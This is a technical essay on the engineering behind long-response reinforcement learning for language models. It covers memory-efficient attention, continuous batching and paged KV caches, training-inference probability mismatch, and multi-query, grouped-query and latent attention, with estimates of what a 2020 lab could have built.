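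Six months before FlashAttention, *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) presented a similar algorithm that computes exact attention block by block without storing the full matrix. At 16,384 tokens, it cut attention's extra memory by a factor of 59 for a forward pass and 32 for training, while running within a few percent of the speed of standard attention. It would have removed the main memory obstacle to a 32,768-token update.

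Rabe and Staats designed their 2021 algorithm to save memory, while Dao and colleagues designed FlashAttention to reduce memory traffic, which also saves time. The FlashAttention paper reports that FlashAttention runs two to four times as fast as standard attention, and that Rabe and Staats's algorithm runs at about the standard speed or slightly slower. Rabe and Staats call their algorithm "very simple", and it needed no new kind of chip, so someone could probably have written it in 2020.

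A developer in 2020 could also have combined two established techniques. One was recomputation, described by 2016, in which the trainer stores only the input to each layer and runs the layer again in the backward pass. The stored inputs take 2 · s · b · h bytes per layer, or 77 GB for all of GPT-3's layers at 32,768 tokens. Korthikanti and colleagues found that recomputation made training 30% to 40% slower.

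Recomputation alone is not enough, because the trainer still needs room for the layer it is currently rerunning, and with standard attention that layer takes 529 GB. The other technique is to split up the heads, which work independently. Megatron-LM already divided them among GPUs in 2019. For eight GPUs, the formula becomes

s · b · h · (10 + 24/8 + 5 · a · s / (8 · h)) bytes per GPU

and gives 70 GB at GPT-3's shape. That is too much for a V100 or the first A100, and barely fits the 80 GB A100 before counting any of the model's weights. Dividing the heads among more GPUs would help, but the GPUs have to exchange data in every layer, which is slow outside a small group with very fast links.

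Each GPU could instead work through its heads one at a time, discarding each matrix and recomputing it in the backward pass. At 32,768 tokens, the matrices for one head take 5.4 GB, which fits on a 32 GB V100. Computing one head's matrix is also enough work to keep the whole GPU busy, so handling the heads in turn should add little time. Attention would take as long as standard attention, plus the time for recomputation. A model as large as GPT-3 would probably have needed recomputation even with FlashAttention, so not all of that extra time is due to lacking FlashAttention.

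Sparse attention avoids the quadratic growth differently, by letting each token attend to only some of the others. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of token pairs to the order of n√n, which for 32,768 tokens is about 6 million per head instead of a billion. They also recomputed attention matrices in the backward pass, wrote fast GPU code, and trained models on sequences tens of thousands of steps long. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the paper, so people at OpenAI had trained models on long sequences five years before o1.

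Sparse attention can be fast. In tests by Dao and colleagues at 4,096 tokens, OpenAI's sparse attention code took 36 milliseconds, standard attention took 50, and FlashAttention took 30. At 32,768 tokens, local attention, in which each token attends only to nearby tokens, took 296 milliseconds, while FlashAttention took 1,876.

Sparse attention, however, changes what the model computes. A base model pretrained with full attention would need further training, and a token late in a solution might lose direct access to the earlier step it depends on. *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (2020) proposed choosing which tokens to connect by their content to reduce this problem. Its model achieved the best results of its time on several long-sequence benchmarks, but these measured how well it predicted text and images, not how well it solved problems over thousands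 of tokens.

We can estimate how much slower the whole update would have been with exact attention but without FlashAttention. Per token, each layer uses about 4 · s · h operations for attention and about 24 · h² for everything else, where s is the sequence length and h is the model's width. At GPT-3's width and 32,768 tokens, attention is therefore about 31% of the arithmetic. If time with FlashAttention is roughly proportional to arithmetic, and attention takes two to four times as long without it, the whole update takes 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. At GPT-2 XL's smaller width, attention is 77% of the arithmetic, and the update takes 1.8 to 3.3 times as long.

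The effect on a complete training step is smaller. Generation took 87% of the time in the Kimi K2 workload, so doubling the time spent on everything else would have made the step only 13% longer.

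## Orca and vLLM: keeping the GPU busy while responses are written

FlashAttention did little to speed up decoding, which takes up most of a training step. Orca (2022) and vLLM (2023), two systems for serving language models to many users, made decoding more efficient by keeping more responses in progress on each GPU. Each time the GPU reads the model's weights, it uses them for every response in the batch, so a batch with empty places generates fewer tokens per read.

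### Static batches and reserved memory

In 2020 and 2021, programs usually generated text in static batches. They started a fixed group of responses together and didn't start any new ones until the longest had finished.

Suppose a batch has eight places, seven responses end after 1,000 tokens, and one runs to 16,000. The batch takes 16,000 decoding steps, enough to produce 128,000 tokens if all eight places stayed full, but the responses contain only 23,000. The other 82% of the batch's capacity goes unused because seven places are idle for 15,000 steps each.

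In simple implementations, the idle places also slow the GPU down. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, explains that a straightforward program pads short responses to the length of the longest. The GPU then keeps computing and storing keys and values for the padding.

Serving systems also wasted memory. Most deep learning software requires an array to occupy one contiguous stretch of memory, and nobody knows in advance how long a response will be, so these systems reserved enough KV cache for the longest response they allowed. OPT-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, needs about 0.8 MB of cache per token. If a model with the same cache size per token could write 16,000 tokens, the eight responses in the example would reserve 105 GB, although the unfinished ones together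 never need more than 13 GB at any moment.

Kwon and colleagues tested existing systems on requests with realistic lengths and found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the KV cache memory held actual tokens.

### Orca's scheduling

Orca introduced iteration-level scheduling, now usually called continuous batching. After each decoding step, the scheduler removes finished responses and puts waiting requests in their places. A new request waits for one step instead of for the whole batch to finish. In the example, the GPU could use the seven free places to complete another 105 responses of 1,000 tokens while the long one was still running.

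Responses in the same batch can now be at different points, so the system may still be reading the prompt for one while decoding the others. Most parts of the model process each token independently, so the system can send all these tokens through together. Only attention depends on which tokens belong to which response, and computing it without padding requires special GPU code.

The idea is older than Orca. Cellular batching, published in 2018 for recurrent neural networks, also schedules work at this fine grain, according to Kwon and colleagues. A team in 2020 could have read about it, but would have had to adapt it to a model with a growing KV cache.

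### vLLM's paged cache

Continuous batching can add a response to the batch only if there is enough memory for it. vLLM makes room for more responses with PagedAttention, which is based on a method that operating systems have used since the 1960s to share memory among programs.

vLLM divides the GPU's cache memory into blocks of equal size, each holding 16 tokens by default. When a response begins, it receives only enough blocks for its prompt. Whenever its last block fills up, it gets another from anywhere in memory. A block table records where each part of the response is, and the attention code follows the table to find the keys and values. When the response ends, its blocks go back to the common pool. At most 15 token positions per response are empty at any time, compared with thousands under the old method.

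The lookup slows attention, and Kwon and colleagues found their attention code 20% to 26% slower than the equivalent in FasterTransformer, Nvidia's generation software. But attention is only one part of a decoding step, and the larger batches more than made up for the slowdown.

Paging also lets several responses share a prompt. Their block tables point to the same blocks, and vLLM copies a shared block only when a response needs to write to it. This suits reasoning RL, where a model may write 16 responses to the same problem. With several responses per prompt, sharing saved 6.1% to 9.8% of the cache blocks on short instructions and 16.2% to 30.5% on conversations with longer prompts.

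Sharing the prompt usually saves less memory in reasoning RL, because the responses are much longer than the prompt. For 16 responses of 6,000 tokens to a 200-token problem, it saves about 3%. The GPU also processes the prompt once instead of 16 times, but prefill was already fast.

### How much faster vLLM was

Kwon and colleagues compared vLLM with FasterTransformer and with Orca, which they rebuilt because its code was not public. One version of their Orca always reserved room for 2,048 tokens, and an idealised version was given every response's length in advance. The tests ran OPT models with 13, 66 and 175 billion weights on A100 GPUs. Simulated requests arrived at random times, with prompt and response lengths taken from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

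| Compared with | Scheduling | Cache reserved | Request rate vLLM could sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FasterTransformer | whole batches | maximum length | up to 22 times as high |
| Rebuilt Orca | continuous | maximum length | 2.7 to 8 times as high |
| Rebuilt Orca, lengths known | continuous | actual length | 1.7 to 2.7 times as high |

Multiplying the 22-fold gain over FasterTransformer by the gain over Orca would count paging twice, because the 22-fold gain already includes both continuous batching and paging. It would also be wrong to multiply vLLM's gain over the rebuilt Orca by the speed-up that Orca's developers published, because the two were measured with different models and requests.

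The gains also depend on memory being scarce. With the 175-billion-weight model, eight 80 GB GPUs had 264 GB left for the cache. On short instructions, the versions of Orca that did not reserve memory for the maximum length could also run large batches, so vLLM's advantage over them shrank.

These tests measured how many requests a service could accept before users had to wait too long. A training run has a fixed set of responses to finish and no users waiting, so the time until the last response is done matters more than the wait for any single one.

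### Measurements from RL training

Before reasoning models, developers mostly used RL on language models to make them helpful in conversation. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), a second model estimates how much people would like each response, and that estimate is the reward. Like reasoning RL, RLHF alternates between generating responses and updating the model, but the responses are usually much shorter.

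*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) described Microsoft's software for RLHF. In its benchmark, generation accounted for about 20% of the computation but took most of the time when training a model with 1.3 billion weights. The software generated up to nine times as many tokens per second as Hugging Face's by using faster GPU code and, for models too big for one GPU, splitting each layer across several. Since every answer in the benchmark was 256 tokens long, no place in a batch would have stood idle for long. Ordinary generation code could therefore be made several times faster without continuous batching or paging.

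DeepSpeed-Chat reports that a 13-billion-weight model could generate and learn from 131,900 such answers in nine hours on eight A100s. That is about 130 tokens a second per GPU, including the time for updates. The paper also gives a token total twice as high, which would double the rate. R1-Zero averaged an estimated 58 to 175 tokens a second per GPU. DeepSpeed-Chat's overall throughput was already in the same range, though it had an easier job, with a smaller model and far shorter responses.

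In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared their RLHF software, which generates responses with vLLM, against a version of DeepSpeed-Chat they had tuned. Both systems trained Llama 2 models on 1,024 prompts.

| Model size | Generation time, DeepSpeed-Chat | Generation time, OpenRLHF | Speed-up of generation | Speed-up of whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 590 s | 263 s | 2.2× | 1.8× |
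| 13B | 1,147 s | 372 s | 3.1× | 2.5× |
| 34B | 1,736 s | 721 s | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| 70B | 3,473 s | 2,253 s | 1.5× | 2.3× |

vLLM may deserve more credit than these numbers suggest, because OpenRLHF generated on only a quarter to a half of its GPUs, while DeepSpeed-Chat used all of them. Per generating GPU, OpenRLHF was 3 to 12 times as fast. On the other hand, DeepSpeed-Chat had to fit all four models that this form of RLHF needs onto the same GPUs, which left less memory for the cache and forced it to use small batches. Hu and colleagues credit both vLLM and their way of distributing the models, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

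The most useful test for reasoning RL is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models. The developers added improvements to their RL software one at a time and measured throughput on a machine with eight A100s, allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Software | Tokens per second | Share of memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, static batching | 881 | 12.9% |
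| + continuous batching | 975 | 14.3% |
| + better threading | 1,358 | 19.9% |
| + in-flight weight updates | 2,949 | 43.2% |

Even the setup in the first row used vLLM. The static batching was in the layer above, which gave each copy of vLLM a batch and sent it no more work until the whole batch was done. The table therefore shows the gain from adding better scheduling to a paged cache, a factor of 3.3 in total.

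Continuous batching alone raised throughput by a surprisingly small 11%. Responses in Olmo 3's training averaged 14,628 tokens and the longest was about 32,000, so static batching could have wasted up to 54% of the capacity. Removing all of that waste would have doubled the throughput.

The probable reason is that each copy of vLLM still had to finish all its responses before it could take new weights from the trainer. As responses finished, continuous batching had no new requests to replace them, so the batch emptied at every update. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, observed the same effect in vLLM and SGLang, another serving engine. When they sent requests in groups and waited for each group to finish, throughput fell at the end while a few hard problems kept running. In extreme cases, cache use swung between 3% and 70%.

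In-flight updates remove the wait. The trainer sends new weights while responses are half written, and the engine continues from its existing cache. As with partial rollouts, one response can then contain text from several versions of the model. Some of its stored keys and values also come from older weights than the ones now using them. The Olmo developers found no loss of accuracy. With continuous batching and in-flight updates, one pass through their training problems took seven days on five machines, down from 14 days on nine.

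*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another open reasoning model, describes the same combination as critical for scaling RL to long responses. Olmo's results support a weaker claim, because training worked without these techniques but took 3.6 times as many machine-days.

### What could a laboratory have done in 2020?

RL is easier to schedule than a public service because all the prompts are available at the start and the responses can be finished in any order. Simple methods could therefore have recovered part of the gain.

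One is to stop all responses at a set length, drop the finished ones, and regroup the rest into full batches. Suppose a training step needs 80 responses, in ten groups like the one in the first example. A program could stop at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table compares this with other schedules for a model with GPT-2 XL's shape, assuming room for eight full caches (39 GB). Total data read is a rough guide to time, because memory bandwidth limits decoding.

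| Schedule, eight places | Decoding steps | Data read from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Static batches with padding | 160,000 | 3,650 TB |
| Static batches, finished responses dropped | 160,000 | 900 TB |
| Stopping and regrouping | 40,000 | 530 TB |
| Continuous batching | 32,000 to 43,000 | 500 to 540 TB |

Most of the saving comes from not processing padding. Regrouping then cuts the number of steps by three quarters, but it cuts the data read by only about 40%, because the GPU has to read the caches of unfinished responses under any schedule. For a model with a smaller cache per token, the reduction in data read would be closer to three quarters.

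Continuous batching is hardly better than regrouping here, but the example favors regrouping because all the short responses end exactly at the first stop. Real responses would end at various points and leave places in the batch idle until the next stop. With regrouping, the program would also have to reread about 150,000 tokens of saved text or keep their caches somewhere. Rereading processes tokens in parallel, and vLLM can also use it to restore responses it has evicted from memory.

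Sorting the responses by length would also take 40,000 steps in this example, if their lengths were known in advance. The program could estimate them from earlier attempts at the same problems.

A server could also store a cache without reserving memory for the full length. Hugging Face's early GPT-2 code takes memory only as needed, but it copies the entire cache to add each new token. A better method would be to reserve room for 1,000 tokens and move the cache to a space twice as large whenever it filled up. Copying would then be rare. A GPT-2 XL response that grew to 16,000 tokens would copy 4.6 GB in total, while the GPU read 50 TB of weights to write it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists avoiding such copying as an advantage of paging, but compared with doubling, the saving would be small. After the first move, at least half of the reserved space would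 always hold tokens, more than the 20% to 38% that Kwon and colleagues measured.

None of these methods can speed up the last few responses when no other work is waiting. In *RL Training with vLLM Rollout*, a thread on vLLM's forum, one user posted a log from March 2025 of a run that stopped every 1,000 tokens and regrouped. Each of 20 engines began with 410 responses and had 20 left after the first stop, three after the second and one after the third. Another user tried the method and saw no significant improvement in tokens per second. vLLM already drops finished responses by itself, so regrouping could add little.

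A laboratory in 2020 could thus have had much of what Orca and vLLM later provided, at least in scheduling and memory, but it would have had to write and debug the software itself. Its first version might not have been any faster. The Olmo developers' first version of continuous batching was slower than static batching until they added a separate thread to keep the queue full.

### Moving weights to the generator

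Using a serving engine for training adds the work of sending it new weights after each update, and the trainer often divides those weights among GPUs differently. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, this transfer took OpenRLHF 4 seconds for the 7B model and 112 seconds for the 70B model, or 1% to 2.5% of the total time. DeepSpeed-Chat, which uses the same GPUs for training and generating responses, spent 8% to 12% of its time switching between them.

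### When generator and trainer disagree

A more troublesome problem is that the trainer and the engine assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The two programs use different GPU code, and a serving engine may also change the order of its additions when the batch size changes. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that two programs can differ even if both store numbers in the same 16-bit format, because one may round between two operations where the other keeps the more precise value.

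Most of these differences are tiny, but they can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The runs were identical except that one used vLLM and the other used VeXact, a slower generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280, then its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score kept rising and reached 0.534.

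When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained with GRPO, the average reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 in one setup and almost to zero in another. In the first ten steps of a test with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way, falling when the advantage was positive or rising when it was negative.

The usual remedy is to weight each token's contribution to the update:

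weight = trainer's probability / generator's probability

If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the generator gave it 0.4, the weight is 1.25. A few tokens get enormous weights that can dominate the update, so developers cap the weights or leave those tokens out. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the extra calculation adds about 25% to the computation in the training part of a step. If generation takes 87% of the step, as in the Kimi K2 workload, the whole step takes only about 3% longer.

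Where to set the cap is less obvious. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the weight mixes two things, the size of the disagreement and the model's confidence:

weight = p + (1 − p) · D

Here p is the trainer's probability for the token, and D is the trainer's odds for it divided by the generator's. If D is 1.5, the weight is 1.25 for a token with p = 0.5 and only 1.005 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap on the weight therefore mainly affects tokens the model is unsure about. Yu and colleagues cap D instead, and their method had the best average score among those they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

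The mismatch affects mixture-of-experts models most. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, and the error spreads through all later layers. One current remedy that *FP8-RL* (2026) lists is to record the experts chosen during generation and reuse them in training.

Developers can also remove the mismatch at its source, as VeXact does. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), making vLLM and the trainer compute identical probabilities raised the final score on grade-school mathematics from 0.60 to 0.73. Numerical safeguards can slow generation, though. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), about a later model in the Olmo family, reports that a vLLM setting needed for numerical stability cut throughput on 4,000-token responses from about 3,000 tokens a second to about 1,400.

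Some runs don't need these measures. The Olmo developers first trained their 7B reasoning model without the weighting described above, and a later run with the weighting, on newer software, performed about the same.

A lab in 2020 would probably have had less trouble with mismatch. If it had generated responses with its training code, the two sets of probabilities would have been closer. They still would not have been identical, because decoding handles tokens one at a time and training handles them in parallel. The number format would also have helped. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with low precision. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in the older FP16. When they switched to FP16, the mismatch almost disappeared and training became more stable. Nvidia's GPUs have supported BF16 only since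 the A100, so anyone training in 16 bits on the earlier V100 would already have been using FP16.

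## Multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention: making the KV cache smaller

Paging and continuous batching let a GPU fill its memory with useful keys and values, but they don't reduce the space each token takes up. That requires changing the model's design or storing the keys and values at lower precision.

### Why long responses make the cache the main cost

The GPU rereads a response's growing cache at every decoding step, so the total cache it reads for one response grows with the square of the response's length. It also reads the weights at every step, but that amount stays constant and is shared across the whole batch.

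A model with 13 billion weights and GPT-3's design has 26 GB of weights and 0.82 MB of cache per token. If it writes 16 responses at a time, they share each reading of the weights, so a sixteenth of that reading counts toward each response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the GPU reads 0.4 TB of cache and 1.6 TB of weights, so the cache makes up 20% of the reading. For a response of 32,768 tokens, it reads 440 TB of cache and 53 TB of weights, and the cache's share rises to 89%.

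Measurements on current hardware show the same pattern. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025) timed Qwen3-8B on an H100 as it generated 8,192-token responses in a batch of 128. Reading the cache took an average of 21 milliseconds per step, over 70% of the total time.

### Multi-query attention

In ordinary multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in November 2019 that each head keep its own queries while all heads share a single set of keys and values. The heads can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ. This design, called multi-query attention, divides the size of the KV cache by the number of heads, which is 96 for GPT-3.

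Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, also worked out how much memory traffic decoding needs for each arithmetic operation. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio is

multi-head: n/d + 1/b

multi-query: 1/d + n/(d · h) + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d the model's width, h the number of heads and b the number of responses in the batch. The chip's arithmetic units are busy only if the ratio is far below 1. A larger batch reduces 1/b but does nothing for n/d. At GPT-3's width of 12,288 and a length of 8,192 tokens, n/d is 0.67, and sharing the keys and values among 96 heads brings it down to 0.007.

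Shazeer tested multi-query attention on a translation model with 211 million weights and eight heads, and widened other layers to keep the number of weights the same. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set. On the test set, with a more thorough search for the best translation, it rose from 28.4 to 28.5. In a language model of similar size, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Using fewer or smaller heads instead raised it to between 30.9 and 31.2.

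Decoding time fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. An eightfold smaller cache can't by itself explain this twelvefold speedup. Training time barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, so a laboratory that mainly cared about pretraining had little to gain. The translations in the speed test were only 128 tokens long, so the effect on the quality of long chains of thought remained unknown.

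### How long a context fits on PaLM

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion weights. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) compared PaLM with a variant that had ordinary multi-head attention. It calculated the longest context that would fit for each model on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, with 30% of their memory set aside for the cache.

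| Design | Longest context, 128 sequences | Longest context, 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1,320 tokens | 330 tokens |
| Multi-query, cache split by head | 660 tokens | 165 tokens |
| Multi-query, cache split by sequence | 43,000 tokens | 10,700 tokens |

The middle row is the worst because large models usually spread their attention heads over many chips. If all heads share one set of keys and values, every chip needs a full copy of it, and the saving disappears. PaLM's heads are also twice as large as those of the multi-head variant, so each chip stores twice as much. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the complete cache of a few sequences. The chips must then exchange queries and results at every step, but these are much smaller than the cache.

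With this layout, attention took between 8% and 31% of the running time at lengths of 8,192 to 32,768 tokens.

With multi-head attention, these 64 chips could still have generated long responses, but only five at a time. The memory that holds 128 sequences of 1,320 tokens holds five of 32,768. The chips would have had to read over a terabyte of weights to produce five tokens. With multi-query attention and the better layout, 128 responses of that length fit, so each reading of the weights yields at least 25 times as many tokens.

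### Grouped-query attention

In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise between multi-query and multi-head attention. It divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. With a single group it is multi-query attention, and with one group per query head it is ordinary multi-head attention.

Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 XXL, a Google model that has one part for reading text and another for writing it, to grouped-query attention. Within each group of attention heads, they averaged the matrices that produce keys and values. They then continued pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps, which took about 600 TPUv3 chip-days, or 64 chips running for nine or ten days. They tested the models on summarization, translation and question answering.

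| Model | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, multi-head | 0.37 s | 46.0 |
| T5 XXL, multi-head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |
| T5 XXL, 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |

Grouping thus made the model more than five times as fast while lowering its score by 0.1 points. The grouped version worked reasonably well straight after the averaging, whereas the multi-query version needed the extra training to be useful. Increasing the extra training from 5% to 10% brought diminishing returns.

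This evidence is indirect for reasoning. The longest outputs were 512 tokens, and Ainslie and colleagues themselves call the summarization score flawed. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), which proposes converting existing models to DeepSeek's latent attention, holds that multi-query and grouped-query attention both make models worse. Alibaba nevertheless used grouped-query attention throughout Qwen2 to raise throughput, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), and Qwen2's successors became common starting points for reasoning RL.

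### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 and kept it in V3, the base model of R1-Zero. Each head still has its own keys and values, but the model stores only a compressed vector from which it could rebuild all of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. For a token with internal representation h, each layer computes

compressed vector c = W_down · h (512 numbers)

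keys = W_K · c and values = W_V · c (128 heads of 128 numbers each)

positional key = rotate(W_R · h) (64 numbers, shared by all heads)

The cache stores only the compressed vector and the positional key, which together take 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with the same heads would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many.

Rebuilding the keys of every earlier token at every step would cost a great deal of arithmetic, but the model can avoid it. A head's score for a token is the product of its query q and the key W_K · c, and

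qᵀ(W_K · c) = (W_Kᵀ · q)ᵀ c

so the model can transform the one new query and compare it directly with the stored vectors. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of decoding speed, notes that the matrix for the values similarly merges with the layer's output matrix.

The positional key has to stay separate because the model marks a token's position by rotating its key by an angle that depends on the position. If this rotation came between the query and W_K, the transformed query would be different for every earlier token. DeepSeek therefore puts the position into a separate key of 64 numbers.

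During decoding, all 128 heads read the same 576 numbers, much as in multi-query attention. A multi-query version with 128-dimensional heads would store 256 numbers per layer, so DeepSeek's cache is a little over twice the minimum that Shazeer's design allows. The larger cache lets the heads keep distinct keys and values, but this takes more arithmetic per token read.

DeepSeek describes the quality of latent attention as comparable to that of multi-head attention and refers to V2 for the validation. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls latent attention better than multi-head attention, but cites DeepSeek's own paper.

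### Cache sizes compared

The following sizes come from the published configurations and assume 16-bit numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the number of layers and heads for both GPT-3 models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 64 layers, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads for the 32B model. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, gives the 32B model's head size as 128.

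| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache for 32,768 tokens | The same with multi-head attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | multi-head | 4.7 MB | 155 GB | 155 GB |
| GPT-3 13B | multi-head | 0.82 MB | 27 GB | 27 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | grouped-query | 0.26 MB | 8.6 GB | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 0.07 MB | 2.3 GB | 131 GB |

The GPT-3 rows are hypothetical, since the model's context window was limited to 2,048 tokens. Their figures may also be too high. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) explains that GPT-3 alternates ordinary layers with sparse ones. If the sparse layers could discard old tokens, the cache for a long response might be little more than half the size listed.

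Larger models with grouped-query attention need somewhat more KV cache per token than Qwen2.5-32B. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Qwen2.5-72B needs 328 KB per token and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB.

DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses per round when it trained R1-Zero. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, their complete caches would take 4.6 TB with latent attention, 16 TB with grouped-query attention using eight key-value heads, and 262 TB with multi-head attention. The run's 512 GPUs had about 41 TB of memory, part of which held the weights. With multi-head attention, DeepSeek would have had to generate each round in many smaller batches. Grouped-query attention might have been enough to avoid that, so it seems R1-Zero could have done without latent attention.

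### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Cache quantization stores each key and value with less precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache of any of these models without changing their design. Li and colleagues tried two 8-bit formats in vLLM on reasoning models. Models with 14 and 32 billion weights ran faster and lost little accuracy, but one with 7 billion failed almost completely.

Papers disagree more about lower precision. The well-known KIVI method stores keys and values in groups, each with its own scale. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) credits KIVI and a similar method with reaching two to four bits with a small loss of accuracy, although KIVI's scales add about 25% to the stored cache. *PackKV* (2025) found that KIVI did not reliably maintain its accuracy at two bits.

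Long responses are a harder test because errors accumulate as the model builds each token on earlier ones that it wrote with a slightly wrong cache. *KVarN* (2026) traces most of the damage to badly scaled tokens. With a correction for them, it reports almost no loss at 2.3 bits per number, including on AIME problems.

A smaller cache increases throughput mainly by allowing larger batches. In tests with 8,000-token prompts, *D-Quant* (2026) reached 564 tokens a second at its largest batch, compared with 160 for the 16-bit cache at its own largest batch. With small batches it was slower than the 16-bit cache, because unpacking the compressed numbers takes time.

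For RL there is a further cost, because rounding the generator's cache adds to its mismatch with the trainer.

### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention leaves the cache in memory but reads less of it. DeepSeek added such a scheme in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), by training an existing model further. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

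score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small heads, weighted by w. The model then applies latent attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. If it picked 2,048 out of 32,768, attention would read a sixteenth of the cache. The indexer still has to score every token, but *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that its vectors are short, so this takes little compute.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues use sparse attention for self-speculative decoding, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The model reads only the most important part of the cache, often about 5%, when it drafts tokens, and the whole cache when it checks them. The important tokens change as a reasoning model moves from one approach to another, so the system selects them again at every check. On Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, throughput was up to 2.13 times that of vLLM.

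Linear attention, as in the Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention designs, replaces the growing KV cache with a summary of fixed size, so the last token of a long response takes no more computation to generate than the first. But the summary has to preserve whatever the model may need later.

### Why GPT-3 kept multi-head attention

Shazeer published multi-query attention six months before the GPT-3 paper appeared. With it, GPT-3 would have needed 49 KB of cache per token, less than DeepSeek-V3 needs. A response of 32,768 tokens would have needed 1.6 GB instead of 155 GB. By 2022, Google had used the idea in PaLM, and Google-owned DeepMind had used it in its program-writing system AlphaCode.

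OpenAI may have wanted to change as little as possible. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2 except for its attention patterns. The other likely reasons come from papers by Google researchers.

Multi-query attention carried some risk. Shazeer had tested it on models almost a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 and found a slight loss of quality. Ainslie and colleagues later trained several T5 Large models with it from scratch, and all of them had frequent jumps in training error and broke down when fine-tuned on long inputs. PaLM, a very large model, later used the design successfully, but nobody knew in 2020 that this was possible.

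The benefit was also small for the way people used GPT-3. Ainslie and colleagues note that the cache matters less in larger models, because it grows with the model's width while the weights grow with the square of the width. At 2,048 tokens, the cache for one GPT-3 response takes up 9.7 GB, while the weights take up 350 GB. A batch needs 36 full-length responses before the GPUs read as much cache as weights. Large models spread their heads over many chips, so a straightforward version of multi-query attention would have lost its saving, as it did on PaLM before Pope and colleagues changed the layout.

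These reasons apply to a developer who expects short answers. A laboratory that wanted 32,768-token responses in 2020 would have had a strong reason to use Shazeer's design, and it might not have needed to pretrain a new model. Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 with 5% of its original pretraining. If the same fraction had been enough for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, converting it to eight key-value heads would have taken 15 billion more tokens and cut its cache to a twelfth. They did not publish the recipe until 2023, but it consists of averaging some matrices and resuming pretraining.

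## From 2,048 to 128,000 tokens: how context windows grew

A smaller cache alone would not have given GPT-3 a longer context window, because the window also depends on how the model represents each token's position and on the length of its training texts.

### Why GPT-3 stops at 2,048 tokens

Attention by itself ignores word order. A head compares its query with each key separately, so shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the result. GPT-2 and GPT-3 get the order from a learned table with one row per position. Each model adds row 1 to the first token's representation, row 2 to the second's, and so on. GPT-3's table has 2,048 rows, so there is no row to add for a 2,049th token.

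A longer table would take little space. The 2,048 rows hold about 25 million of GPT-3's 175 billion weights, and 32,768 rows would hold about 400 million. But the new rows would start out untrained, and the model could learn them only from texts long enough to use them.

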